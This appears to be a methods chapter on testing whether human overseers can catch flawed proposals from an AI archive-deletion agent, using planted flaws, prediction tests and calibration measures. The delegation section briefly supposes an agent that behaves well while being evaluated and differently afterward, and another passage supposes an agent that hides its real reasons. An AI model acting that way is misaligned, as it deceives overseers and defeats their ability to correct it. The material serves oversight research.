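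The limit also applies only to the claim as stated. An archive agent proposing to delete files might claim that no system on the company's register uses them, and the overseer could confirm this by checking systems at random. But if a paper contract requires the company to keep the files, deleting them would be wrong even though every check passed.

### When to use the test, and what it cannot include

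Planted flaws work well for deference queries where the main danger is that a busy overseer will approve a plausible but flawed proposal, and where a diligent overseer could find the flaw in the time available. They work much less well when there is no clear right answer, because if informed judges disagree about an archive, nobody can say which version of the proposal is flawed.

The test also treats each proposal separately, so it can miss the harmful sequences of actions that Cohen and Hutter warned about. An agent might propose deleting an archive in March and its only backup in June, and each request could look sound by itself. To include such a flaw, the evaluator has to plant it across several queries to the same overseer.

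Planted flaws may be easier to catch than natural ones. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, one language model questioned another about its answers to difficult science questions. When the answering model made its own mistakes, the questioner accepted 15% of the wrong answers unchanged (7 of 47). When the researchers told the model to defend a wrong answer, the questioner accepted 6% or 9%, depending on the instructions. The difference could be chance, since there were only 47 natural mistakes, but Kenton and colleagues found the same pattern. A model may also defend an answer better when it believes the answer is right.

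The same pair of models then worked on a harder set of questions. The questioner declined to accept 68% of the wrong answers as they stood, but it also declined 75% of the right ones. It could not tell right from wrong on this set, even though it had done well on the earlier one. An evaluator should therefore include real mistakes from the agent's past work and report results for each kind of flaw separately. Even real past mistakes may be a poor guide to an agent whose training has rewarded it for getting approval.

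The most serious gap is the flaws that the evaluator didn't think of. Two teams working separately can roughly estimate how many there are. Suppose one team lists 20 kinds of flaw that could make an archive deletion wrong, the other lists 15, and 10 kinds appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's 20. If it finds other kinds equally often, its 15 are half of the total, which is therefore about 30. The two lists together contain 25, so about five kinds are missing from both. The real number is probably higher, because people in the same company tend to think of the same problems. For example, if nobody on either team has worked with paper contracts, both teams may miss the flaws involving them, and the estimate won't account for those flaws.

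## Testing whether the overseer can predict the AI

Planted flaws test overseers on mistakes that an evaluator has thought of. An overseer who knew how the agent reaches its recommendations might also anticipate mistakes that nobody planted. Researchers test for this knowledge by asking people to predict what an AI will output. The test is popular partly because it needs no reference decision. The evaluator only has to run the AI and compare its output with the prediction.

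The test has two forms. In forward simulation, a person predicts the AI's output on a given input, such as whether the archive agent will recommend deleting an archive they have just read about. A test of counterfactual simulatability measures how well an explanation of one case lets a person predict the AI's output on altered versions of it. For example, the overseer reads why the agent favours deleting an archive, then predicts whether it would still favour deletion if a customer owned the files. Here the overseer predicts what the agent would do, whereas in the earlier altered-fact questions they said what they would do themselves.

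### How to run a prediction test

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both forms of the test with 32 trained undergraduates. The students predicted the outputs of two simple programs, one that labelled film reviews as positive or negative and one that estimated from census records whether people earned more than $50,000. In the forward test, each student studied 16 examples with the program's outputs, then predicted its outputs on 16 or 32 new cases. The student then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again. Hase and Bansal took the change in accuracy as the effect of the explanations.

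The first round of predictions is the no-explanation baseline, and the result means little without it. Before seeing any explanations, the students were right about 63% of the time on the film reviews and 71% on the census records. With archives, the baseline could be higher still. If the agent recommends deletion in 85 of 100 cases, an overseer who always predicts deletion scores 85%. The evaluator should also have some overseers review the examples again without explanations, because a second look alone might improve their predictions.

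An explanation can also reveal the answer. Some of the explanations that Hase and Bansal tested include the program's output, so anyone asked to predict the output for the explained case could copy it. An archive explanation that ends with "so these files can go" has the same problem. Hase and Bansal therefore tested people on different cases from the ones explained, or on altered versions of the explained cases.

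Hase and Bansal also included as many cases that the program got wrong as cases it got right. Otherwise, people could do well by working out the right answer themselves and assuming that the program would agree. For example, an engineer who knows which archives are safe could predict a 90%-accurate agent 90% of the time without knowing anything about the agent. They also made people predict every case, so that an explanation couldn't score well by helping with a few easy ones.

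Few of the explanations clearly helped. LIME, which lists the features that most affected an output and their approximate weights, raised accuracy on the census records by 11 points. Another method, which compared each case with a similar known one, raised accuracy on altered cases by about 10 points. These two positive results are weak evidence, because Hase and Bansal compared five methods on four overlapping groupings of the data, and about one of those 20 comparisons would pass the 5% significance threshold by chance even if no method worked. The students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped them with altered cases.

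*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) repeated the forward test on the census records with trained algorithms in place of the students. With 16 training examples, the algorithms scored 82% without explanations and 94% with LIME, while people scored 71% and 82%. The explanations ranked in the same order by score for both groups, but the algorithms made far fewer mistakes. An evaluator could use such algorithms to choose which explanations to test on people, but not to estimate how well people will do.

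### Precision, generality and normalised gain

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, adapted the altered-case test to explanations that language models write about their own answers. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would infer that it also thinks penguins can fly. The evaluator can then ask the model whether penguins can fly. The researchers had language models write the altered questions and had people judge whether the explanation implied an answer to each.

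They defined two measures:

- Precision is the share of altered cases on which the model does what people inferred from the explanation. It leaves out any case for which the explanation implies no answer.
- Generality is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of the cases for which the explanation does imply an answer. It is high if the explanation supports predictions about very different cases.

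Precision leaves out the cases where the overseer can't infer the agent's recommendation. Suppose an evaluator writes ten altered versions of an archive. One explanation lets the overseer infer the recommendation on six of them, and five of those inferences are right, so its precision is 83%. A vaguer explanation supports only two inferences, but both are right, so its precision is 100%. Generality doesn't fully correct for this, because those two cases could be very different from each other. The evaluator should also report the share of altered cases for which the overseer could infer a recommendation.

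On yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77% to 84%, compared with about 50% for guessing. In one example, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, then denied that pork belly would be hard to find there. Precision barely correlated with how plausible people found an explanation (0.01). Noise in the plausibility ratings is unlikely to fully explain this weak correlation, because different people's ratings correlated much better with one another (0.39).

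Precision has no baseline, so it doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, address this with normalised simulatability gain, the share of the possible improvement in prediction that the explanation delivers:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If overseers predict the agent's recommendation correctly 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the normalised gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30. This means the explanation removed a net 30% of the prediction errors. A negative gain means the explanation made predictions worse.

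The measure becomes unstable when the baseline is high. If overseers are already right 98% of the time, a rise to 99% gives a gain of 0.50 and a fall to 97% gives −0.50. The highest possible gain is also lower when the agent answers inconsistently. If the agent gives its usual recommendation in only 95% of repeated runs of the same case, nobody can predict it correctly more than 95% of the time on average. With a baseline of 80%, the highest possible gain is then 0.75, so a gain of 0.30 is 40% of the maximum.

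### Evidence from language models and people

Mayne and colleagues tested explanations from 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. In most of the datasets, the two cases in a pair were real records that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Using real records avoids medically implausible combinations. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, made the predictions, first without the explanation and then with it.

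Every model's explanations improved prediction accuracy on average, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, with normalised gains of 11% to 36.5%. Gains varied widely by subject, from 6% on the moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. Randomness in the models' answers explains only part of why the gains fell short of 100%. Mayne and colleagues ran two of the models repeatedly and calculated that perfect predictors could have reached gains of 78% and 91%, while the actual gains were about 35%.

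Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, a driverless car had to either stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. An overseer who had approved the principle would have wrongly expected the model to stay on course again.

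A gain can be positive even if the explanation doesn't reveal the model's own reasoning. To test for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced some explanations with ones written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. These produced gains of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. So explanations from another model, which had only the question and the answer to work from, provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The remainder suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about it that another model's don't, but the advantage is small.

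Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found something similar when a language model predicted how other models would answer questions about a passage. Giving the predictor one model's step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy by 24 points for that model and by an average of 18 points for two others. Much of the gain therefore came from what the reasoning revealed about the passage, such as that it lacked a date the question asked for. In a deference query, this kind of information is more useful than information about the agent's habits, because the overseer needs to know about the archive. But normalised gain counts both kinds equally.

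Most of these predictors were models, and people may benefit much less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, a normalised gain of about 5%. That is about 14 more correct answers in 700, which could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

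The participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when the altered question depended on a criterion that the explanation had stated and GPT-4 applied again, and that people predicted badly when a convincing detail had no bearing on the new answer. One participant read that carrying mail was less dangerous than certain other jobs, inferred that GPT-4 would classify police officers as being in danger, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

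Results also depended on how Hong and Roth altered the questions. People's accuracy rose by 6 points on questions with added background facts and fell by 2 on questions written by GPT-3.5. With 100 questions of each type, these differences may be due to chance, but starting accuracy varied far more, from 36% to 82%. An evaluator could therefore make the same explanation look useful or useless by choosing which alterations to test. For the archive, the evaluator should choose the alterations before seeing the explanations and include those that matter most to the decision, such as a shorter log search or a contract.

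The same explanations improved a weaker model judge's score by roughly 30 points and a stronger one's by 15. The stronger judge could often predict the answer without help. On one type of question, the weaker judge started at 40.5%, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it often declined to answer. Part of its improvement may have come from guessing more often, which is a good reason to require an answer every time, as Hase and Bansal did.

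Language models may not be reliable substitutes for human overseers in this test. Chen, Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on what an explanation implied about as well as people agreed with one another. But in Hong and Roth's study, the model judge matched people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. An evaluator who wants to use models to save money should first compare their predictions with people's on the same archives.

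### Tools that look inside the AI

The same kind of test can show whether an interpretability tool, which gives information about an AI's internal workings, would help someone predict the AI. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that produces suitable test cases. It searches a model's responses for unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. For example, the model Gemma misstated the range of a short random-number program in 26 of 30 responses. After CHIVE renamed the program's "max" and "min" inputs to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

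A language model (Claude Opus 4.8 in most tests) then estimated the probability that a particular edit would change the behaviour. It saw either the original conversation alone or the conversation with one of three tools that read the target model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. One tool answers questions about the activations, another describes them in words, and the third breaks them down into labelled features. None of the tools improved predictions across two target models and three families of predictor.

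The tools usually detected both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour it affected, but not that the feature influenced the behaviour. The tool that describes activations in words gave the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. An overseer could have the same problem if a tool showed that the agent had registered both a clean log and a file name containing "test", but not which one led it to recommend deletion.

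This is good evidence against assuming that an internal view makes an AI predictable, though only for these tools and for behaviour that a change in the prompt can explain. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that anyone with access to the model could run the edited prompt instead of predicting the result. An archive overseer could likewise have the agent reconsider the case with a thirty-day search. For a single query, this would usually be quicker and more reliable than training the overseer to predict the answer.

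The study also found no sign that models have special knowledge of themselves. A model trained to predict its own behaviour did so no better than a different model trained on the same data. This adds to the doubt about how much an AI's account of itself depends on self-knowledge, though it doesn't directly contradict Mayne and colleagues, who compared explanations from models without such training.

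### Predicting the agent and judging the archive

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, reviewed 32 papers that tested people's understanding of an AI. They found that every measure concerned one of three things: the model's decision boundary, the task's decision boundary or the model's errors. A decision boundary separates cases that get different answers. The model's boundary is based on the AI's answers, and the task's boundary on the correct answers. The model's errors are the cases where the two answers differ.

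| What the overseer understands | Question about an archive | Who mainly needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The model's boundary | Will the agent recommend deletion? | An auditor checking that the agent follows a rule |
| The task's boundary | Should the company delete it? | The overseer deciding the case |
| The model's errors | Is the agent's recommendation wrong? | A developer correcting the agent, or an overseer deciding whether to follow it |

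If the overseer can see the agent's recommendation and has only two options, knowing whether the recommendation is wrong is the same as knowing which option is right, but the overseer can know how the agent decides without knowing which option is right.

Suppose the agent recommends deleting any archive that nothing has read for thirty days, and its explanation states this rule clearly. An overseer who learns the rule can predict every recommendation and would score 100% on a prediction test. Of 100 archives, the agent recommends deleting 90, and 80 of those deletions are safe while 10 are harmful. If the overseer concludes from the agent's consistency that it must be reliable and approves all 90, the company averages −2 per query and the recovered share is −25%, which is worse than if the overseer had refused everything.

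Chen, Feng and colleagues prove a more general version of this point. Unless people already know something about the task, an explanation derived from the model can improve their understanding of the model's boundary, but not of the task's boundary or the model's errors. Their proof assumes that the explanation only describes how the model treats the input. An archive explanation can also report facts about the archive, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit. But the overseer still has to know what those facts imply, such as that a job that runs once a year won't show up in a thirty-day search.

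An overseer can also decide well without knowing much about how the agent works. Suppose the agent really recommended deletion because the file name contained "test", but its explanation correctly reports a clean year-long search. The explanation misrepresents the agent's reasoning, and a prediction test could expose this by changing the file name, but approval is still right given the search evidence. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that a faithful explanation may still fail to help anyone decide, which is true of the thirty-day rule. They also argue that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That seems too strong when the overseer can check the reported facts, although an agent that hides its real reason may also have left out facts that count against deletion.

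*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether success at predicting an AI carries over to decisions. The task was to judge from a photograph of a meal whether its fat content exceeded a given percentage. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, explained its answers either by showing photographs of similar meals or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

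In the prediction experiment, 183 people saw the explanation and the meal's true fat content, then predicted the AI's answer. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. Another 102 people made the decision themselves. Those without help were right 46% of the time, those who saw only the AI's answer 68%, and those who also saw explanations 74%. The explanations therefore improved on the AI's answer alone, though people who always followed the AI would have scored 75%.

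When the AI was wrong, people made the right decision 63% of the time if it showed similar meals and 48% of the time if it listed ingredients. The prediction test had not shown this difference, which would matter a great deal to an overseer whose job is to stop bad proposals. People's opinions would have been no better a guide. Most people in the prediction experiment preferred the AI that showed similar meals, but most in the decision experiment preferred and trusted the one that listed ingredients, even though it left them less able to catch errors.

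Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. But they compared only two kinds of explanation, and different people took part in each experiment. The results therefore show that a prediction test can miss an important difference between explanations, but not that people who predict an AI well are no better at making decisions.

They suggest that the tests disagree because people can't predict the AI without studying its explanation, but can make a decision while barely reading it. When 11 other people made the decisions while thinking aloud, most preferred the similar meals, as people in the prediction experiment had. Describing their thoughts may have made them pay more attention to the explanations. An evaluator who runs both tests on the same overseers should therefore ask the prediction questions after all the decisions, because asking them earlier could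 make the overseers more careful than usual.

### Deciding how much to delegate

Prediction matters much more when the overseer is approving a standing policy. Suppose the company is deciding whether to let the agent delete archives without asking. The overseer won't see the future cases, so the value of the permission depends on what the agent will do in them. A large part of what the overseer needs is therefore to understand accurately how the agent behaves, though the overseer also needs to know which deletions are harmful. Chen, Zhong and colleagues similarly argue that people need to understand an AI's behaviour to deploy it appropriately, although they did not test this use.

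Even here, high accuracy isn't enough. Suppose the overseer believes that the agent deletes an archive only after a clean search of a year's logs. If that were true, delegation would be worth 800 − 500 = +300 per 100 archives. In fact, the agent accepts a clean thirty-day search, so delegation is worth 800 − 1,000 = −200. The two rules lead to different decisions on only five of the 100 archives, and deleting any of those five is harmful. The overseer would predict the agent correctly 95% of the time and still approve a policy that loses money.

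Each wrong prediction should therefore be weighted by the loss or missed gain it would mean for the company. If the overseer expects the agent to keep an archive, but the agent deletes it and the deletion is harmful, the unexpected loss is 100. If the overseer expects the agent to delete an archive that is safe to delete, but the agent keeps it, the company misses a gain of only 10. The evaluator should also let the overseer predict that the agent will stop and ask, because leaving doubtful cases to a person can make a policy much safer.

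The most direct test is to have overseers set the policy. The evaluator could randomly assign them to see the agent's recommendations on a set of archives with or without explanations, then have each overseer choose which kinds of archive the agent may delete on its own. The evaluator could then run the agent on other archives from the company's past, without deleting anything, to see what each policy would have gained or lost. If overseers with explanations choose better policies, the explanations helped them delegate. The evaluator can then use the other overseers' predictions to find out why they chose badly. For instance, they may have thought the agent always searched a full year.

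This test would still depend on the agent continuing to behave as it did on the old archives. Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure describes average cases and may not give enough assurance where safety is critical. They also tested models that had no clear reason to misrepresent themselves, and occasionally saw signs that a model had recognised it was being evaluated. An agent rewarded in training for gaining wider permissions might match its explanation during the test and behave differently afterwards. The company could limit the damage by having the agent move files to cheaper storage for a year before deleting them, and withdrawing the permission whenever the company replaces the underlying model.

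## Checking whether the overseer knows how much they know

An overseer who doesn't understand a case can still avoid a bad decision if they realise they don't understand it. They can refuse, ask the agent another question, or pass the case to an expert. An overseer who wrongly believes they understand the case has no reason to do any of these. The evaluator should therefore measure overseers' confidence as well as their decisions.

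Suppose the archive's overseer can call a storage engineer who always finds out whether a deletion is safe, using time worth 5. If the chance of harm is *p*, a call is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 5, because the company then deletes only safe archives. Approval is still worth 10 − 110*p* and refusal 0, so calling is the best option when *p* is between 5% and 50%. An overseer who puts the chance at 3% when the evidence supports 12% will approve, which loses 3.2 on average, whereas a call would have gained 3.8.

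### Asking for a probability

The evaluator asks each overseer for the probability that the deletion would cause harm, once before they read the explanation and once after. The overseer then approves, refuses or calls the engineer. The first estimate should be close to 20%, since the overseer knows the base rate. A very different figure suggests they either missed the base rate or already knew something about the archive.

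"How confident are you in your decision?" is a worse question because it is ambiguous. Suppose an overseer rightly refuses a deletion that has a 20% chance of causing harm. They might report 100% confidence because refusing is clearly the better choice, or 20% because the refusal will probably turn out to have been unnecessary.

The evaluator then needs a scoring rule that rewards honest answers. A rule is proper if people get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, is proper. The outcome is 1 if the deletion is harmful and 0 if it is safe, so lower scores are better. If someone believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, they can expect a score of:

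*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The expected squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't) is lowest when people state the probability they believe. Scoring the absolute difference would encourage them to exaggerate. Someone who believes 20% would expect an average difference of 0.32 if they said 20%, but only 0.20 if they said 0%.

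### Calibration and discrimination

Two overseers can get the same Brier score for different reasons, so the evaluator should split the score into parts. Group the *N* estimates by the probability stated. Let *n*ₖ be the number of cases in group *k*, *p*ₖ the stated probability, *o*ₖ the share of those cases that are harmful, and *o* the share of all cases that are harmful. Then:

Brier score = Σ(*n*ₖ/*N*)(*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − Σ(*n*ₖ/*N*)(*o*ₖ − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*)

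The first term measures calibration, or how closely the stated probabilities match how often harm occurs. It is 0 if 6% of the archives rated at 6% are harmful, 40% of those rated at 40% are harmful, and so on. The second term measures discrimination, or how well the estimates separate archives with different chances of harm. The third depends only on the base rate, so the overseer can't change it.

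An overseer who answers 20% for every archive is perfectly calibrated, because 20% of the archives are harmful. But they know nothing about any particular archive, so their discrimination is 0 and their Brier score is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16.

Now suppose the overseer learns the result of the year-long log search for each of 100 archives. All 80 safe archives and 5 of the 20 harmful ones pass, and the other 15 fail. An overseer who answers 6% for those that pass and 100% for those that fail is still calibrated, but their discrimination is 0.113 and their Brier score falls to 0.047. The table compares this overseer with three others who have to approve or refuse without calling the engineer.

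| Answer if the search is clean | Answer if it is not | Calibration term | Discrimination term | Brier score | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0 |
| 6% | 100% | 0 | 0.113 | 0.047 | 3 |
| 12% | 100% | 0.003 | 0.113 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 6% | 60% | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.071 | 3 |

The overseer who answers 12% has almost the best Brier score, but 12% is above the approval threshold of 1 in 11 (about 9%), so they refuse every deletion and the company gains nothing from the search. The overseer who answers 60% when harm is certain makes a much larger error, but it doesn't change their decision, because they would also refuse at 100%.

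An error in the estimate causes the company a loss only if the stated and true chances fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The loss is then |10 − 110*p*|, where *p* is the true chance. An error of a few points can therefore cause a loss only when the true chance is close to the threshold. The Brier score doesn't reflect this because it is equivalent to averaging the overseer's losses over every possible threshold with equal weight. The evaluator should therefore also report the loss at the company's threshold.

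Checking calibration near the threshold takes many cases. If an overseer estimates a 6% chance of harm for each of a set of archives and the true rate is 12%, the evaluator would need the outcomes of about 150 such archives to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing the overseer's estimates with those of informed judges takes fewer cases.

### Confidence in one's own decisions

Psychologists also measure metacognitive sensitivity, which is whether people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. *How to measure metacognition* distinguishes it from metacognitive bias, a person's overall level of confidence regardless of whether they are right. If one overseer is 95% sure of every decision and another is 55% sure of every decision, they differ in bias, but neither has any sensitivity.

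A common measure of sensitivity is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that an overseer was more confident in a randomly chosen right decision than in a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means that the overseer's confidence gives no information about whether a decision is right, and an AUC of 1 means that the overseer was more confident in every right decision than in any wrong one.

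The AUC tends to be higher on easier tasks, so an explanation that makes the archive decision easier could raise the AUC without making overseers better at judging their own decisions. *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2012) proposes a measure called meta-d′ to address this problem. The signal-detection measure *d′* describes how well someone tells flawed proposals from sound ones. Meta-d′ is the *d′* that would produce the person's confidence ratings if their confidence made full use of the evidence behind their decisions.

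*Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d′* describes comparing meta-d′ with d′ by subtraction or as a ratio. If an overseer has a d′ of 1.68 and a meta-d′ of 0.84, the ratio is 0.5, so their confidence reflects much less of the evidence than their decisions do. Maniscalco and Lau, in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, extend the method to one kind of response at a time. An evaluator could use this to study approvals separately, since misplaced confidence in a harmful approval is so damaging.

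These measures need far more decisions than most tests of overseers would provide. An evaluator needs about 200 decisions from someone who is right 65% of the time to have an 80% chance of telling an AUC of 0.62 from one of 0.5. For someone who is right 95% of the time, the evaluator needs about 950, because that person makes so few mistakes to compare. A stable estimate of meta-d′ for one person also usually takes hundreds of decisions. Methods that model a group together need fewer from each person, so an evaluator with 20 cases per overseer should compare groups of overseers instead of rating individuals.

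### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out how the devices worked and rate themselves again. The ratings fell, an effect they named the illusion of explanatory depth. In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues found that non-technical users who were given explanations of an AI's predictions also rated their understanding of the AI lower after the researchers had examined that understanding.

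An evaluator can look for this illusion by asking the overseer to rate their understanding, write down why a clean year-long search justifies approval when a clean thirty-day search does not, and then rate their understanding again. A large drop in the rating means the overseer had been relying on a feeling of understanding. Like the questions about facts, this exercise should come after the decision.

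### What AI explanations do to confidence

Longer explanations can make people more confident without making them better at judging the AI. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated the probability that a language model's answers were right. When people saw the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal probabilities for the same answers had AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78, so the explanations left out useful information the models had about their own reliability.

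Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident with long explanations than with short ones, and more confident with short ones than with none. But their AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the bare phrase, and the data moderately favoured no difference between the two.

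People's confidence was better calibrated, and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, when the model's wording matched its internal probability. The researchers estimated this by selecting suitable responses from data they had already collected, so it still needs a direct test. People's own answers to the questions did not become more accurate. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and newer models may express uncertainty differently.

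In Hong and Roth's prediction study, confidence also rose far more than accuracy when participants saw explanations. But every participant saw the explanations in the second round, so some of the added confidence could have come from seeing the questions twice.

Using an AI can also lead people to overestimate how well they did. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, had 246 people answer 20 logic questions from a law school admission test with help from ChatGPT. They got 13.0 right on average, versus 9.5 for people without AI in an earlier study, but thought they had got 16.5 right. Their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 on right answers and 77 on wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.62. Those who reported more technical knowledge of AI tended to overestimate their scores slightly more. A second study, with 452 people, included its own group without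 AI and found the same pattern, even though it paid people for judging their own performance accurately.

Fernandes and colleagues note that 36 of the 246 people had confidence ratings that were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is weak evidence about those individuals, because with about 13 right and 7 wrong answers each, chance alone would give people's AUCs a standard deviation of about 0.13, and the actual standard deviation was 0.11. The study also looked at chatting with an AI in general, so it doesn't show that the explanations in particular caused the overestimates.

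The more recent *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found no clear harm to people's self-knowledge. It compared 704 people in five groups, one of which had no AI. People in every group slightly underestimated their scores on a six-question final test. The average AUC was 0.75 in the group without AI and 0.70 in the group with an ordinary AI assistant, a difference that could easily be chance. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.04 to 0.14, so the study can't rule out a sizeable loss of sensitivity. This analysis also had to exclude 303 people who got every question right or every question wrong, a problem that a short test of overseers would share.

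### Explanations that match what people already believe

An explanation can also raise confidence by repeating what the overseer already thinks. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, studied this at a European public employment agency, where counsellors rated each newly unemployed person's risk of staying out of work for a year or more. All the counsellors saw an algorithm's rating and could replace it with their own. Counsellors at three job centres also saw the six factors that contributed most to the algorithm's rating, while those at three others did not.

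The researchers estimated which factors, such as age, drove the counsellors' own judgements. They then compared cases where at least four of these factors were among the algorithm's top six with cases where none were. Showing the explanation raised confidence by 0.28 points more, on a scale from 1 to 5, when at least four factors matched than when none did. The difference shrank to 0.03 when the comparison cases had up to two matching factors.

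These effects are small, and the evidence for them is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest. The researchers assigned whole job centres to the two conditions, but their main significance test shuffled individual observations. With six centres there are only 20 ways to choose the three that get explanations, so a test that shuffled the centres could not give a one-sided *p*-value below 0.05. Wan and colleagues reply that differences between centres would be unlikely to produce an effect that grew with the amount of overlap. This is a reasonable point, but the study still needed more centres.

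In the archive case, an overseer who believes that old files are usually worthless may become more confident when the explanation gives the files' age, even if old files are equally common in safe and harmful archives. The evaluator can test this by asking overseers beforehand which facts they consider important, then adding some of those facts to explanations where they are irrelevant to the decision. If the overseers' estimates of the chance of harm fall, the explanation has raised their confidence without giving them a reason for it.

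Explanations that contradict people's beliefs can reduce their overconfidence. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) asked 149 German estate agents to predict the listing prices of four apartments to within 10%. A randomly chosen group saw graphs of how features such as living space affected an AI's predictions. On average, agents without the graphs overestimated their own accuracy by 43.3 percentage points, and those with them by 29.3.

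The agents' calibration improved because their confidence fell from 54.2% to 43.7%, while their accuracy did not change significantly. They were right only 10.8% of the time without the graphs and 14.4% with them, so almost any loss of confidence would have improved their calibration. In a second experiment, with 200 finance and insurance professionals, the effect occurred mainly when the AI's logic differed from their own.

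### Offering a real way out

The estate agents could hand each prediction to the AI, and those who saw the graphs did so more often and more effectively. They chose without seeing the AI's prediction, and they still had to make their own prediction for every case they handed over. This second requirement removed the temptation to delegate just to save time and showed how well they would have done alone. An evaluator who lets overseers call an engineer can copy both features. Overseers should record whether they would approve or refuse before they call the engineer.

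Calls must also carry a penalty and get a real answer. Without a penalty, overseers have no reason to decide any case themselves, and if nobody answers, saying they would call is only another confidence rating. The evaluator could deduct 5 from the overseer's score for each call and have an engineer report what the full file shows.

Calls are worth more when the overseer makes them on cases they would otherwise get wrong. Out of 100 proposals, the even-handed overseer from the planted-flaw test wrongly refuses 16 safe deletions and wrongly approves 4 harmful ones, for an average payoff of 2.4. If they make 20 calls on cases chosen at random, they correct a fifth of their mistakes and the average payoff rises only to about 2.5. If the 20 calls include 8 of the wrong refusals and 3 of the wrong approvals, it rises to 5.2.

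The recorded decisions let the evaluator measure this directly, without a confidence scale. With the well-placed calls, the overseer would have been wrong in 11 of the 20 cases they passed on (55%) and was wrong in 9 of the 80 they kept (11%). With random calls, both figures would be about 20%.

An overseer who became less sure about every archive would make more calls but wouldn't choose the cases any better. In a working-paper version of the estate-agent study, von Zahn and colleagues report that explanations only partly improved how well people's confidence tracked their performance, and warn that explanations may also lower confidence when people are doing well.

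Doubt may even make decisions worse when people can't hand the case to someone else. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on the employment counsellors, found that they made worse decisions when the explanation showed a factor that conflicted with their beliefs. The researchers suggest that the conflict drew attention away from other relevant factors. Disagreement may have helped the estate agents and hurt the counsellors partly because the estate agents could hand the case over, while the counsellors had to settle on a rating themselves.

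### What calibration can show

Good calibration alone is weak evidence that an explanation has given the overseer any knowledge, because an overseer can be calibrated by repeating the base rate. Good discrimination is stronger evidence, but if the agent includes an accurate estimate of the chance of harm with each recommendation, an overseer can copy it, get a good Brier score and decide well without learning anything about the archives.

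If the explanation includes the agent's estimate, the bare-recommendation group should therefore see that estimate too. If the overseers with the explanation then discriminate better, place their calls better and make more valuable decisions than this group, that would support the claim that the explanation transferred knowledge the decision needed. If only their confidence becomes more accurate, as in the analysis by Steyvers and colleagues, they have learned when to doubt the agent but not what to do instead, which is useful mainly if they can escalate.

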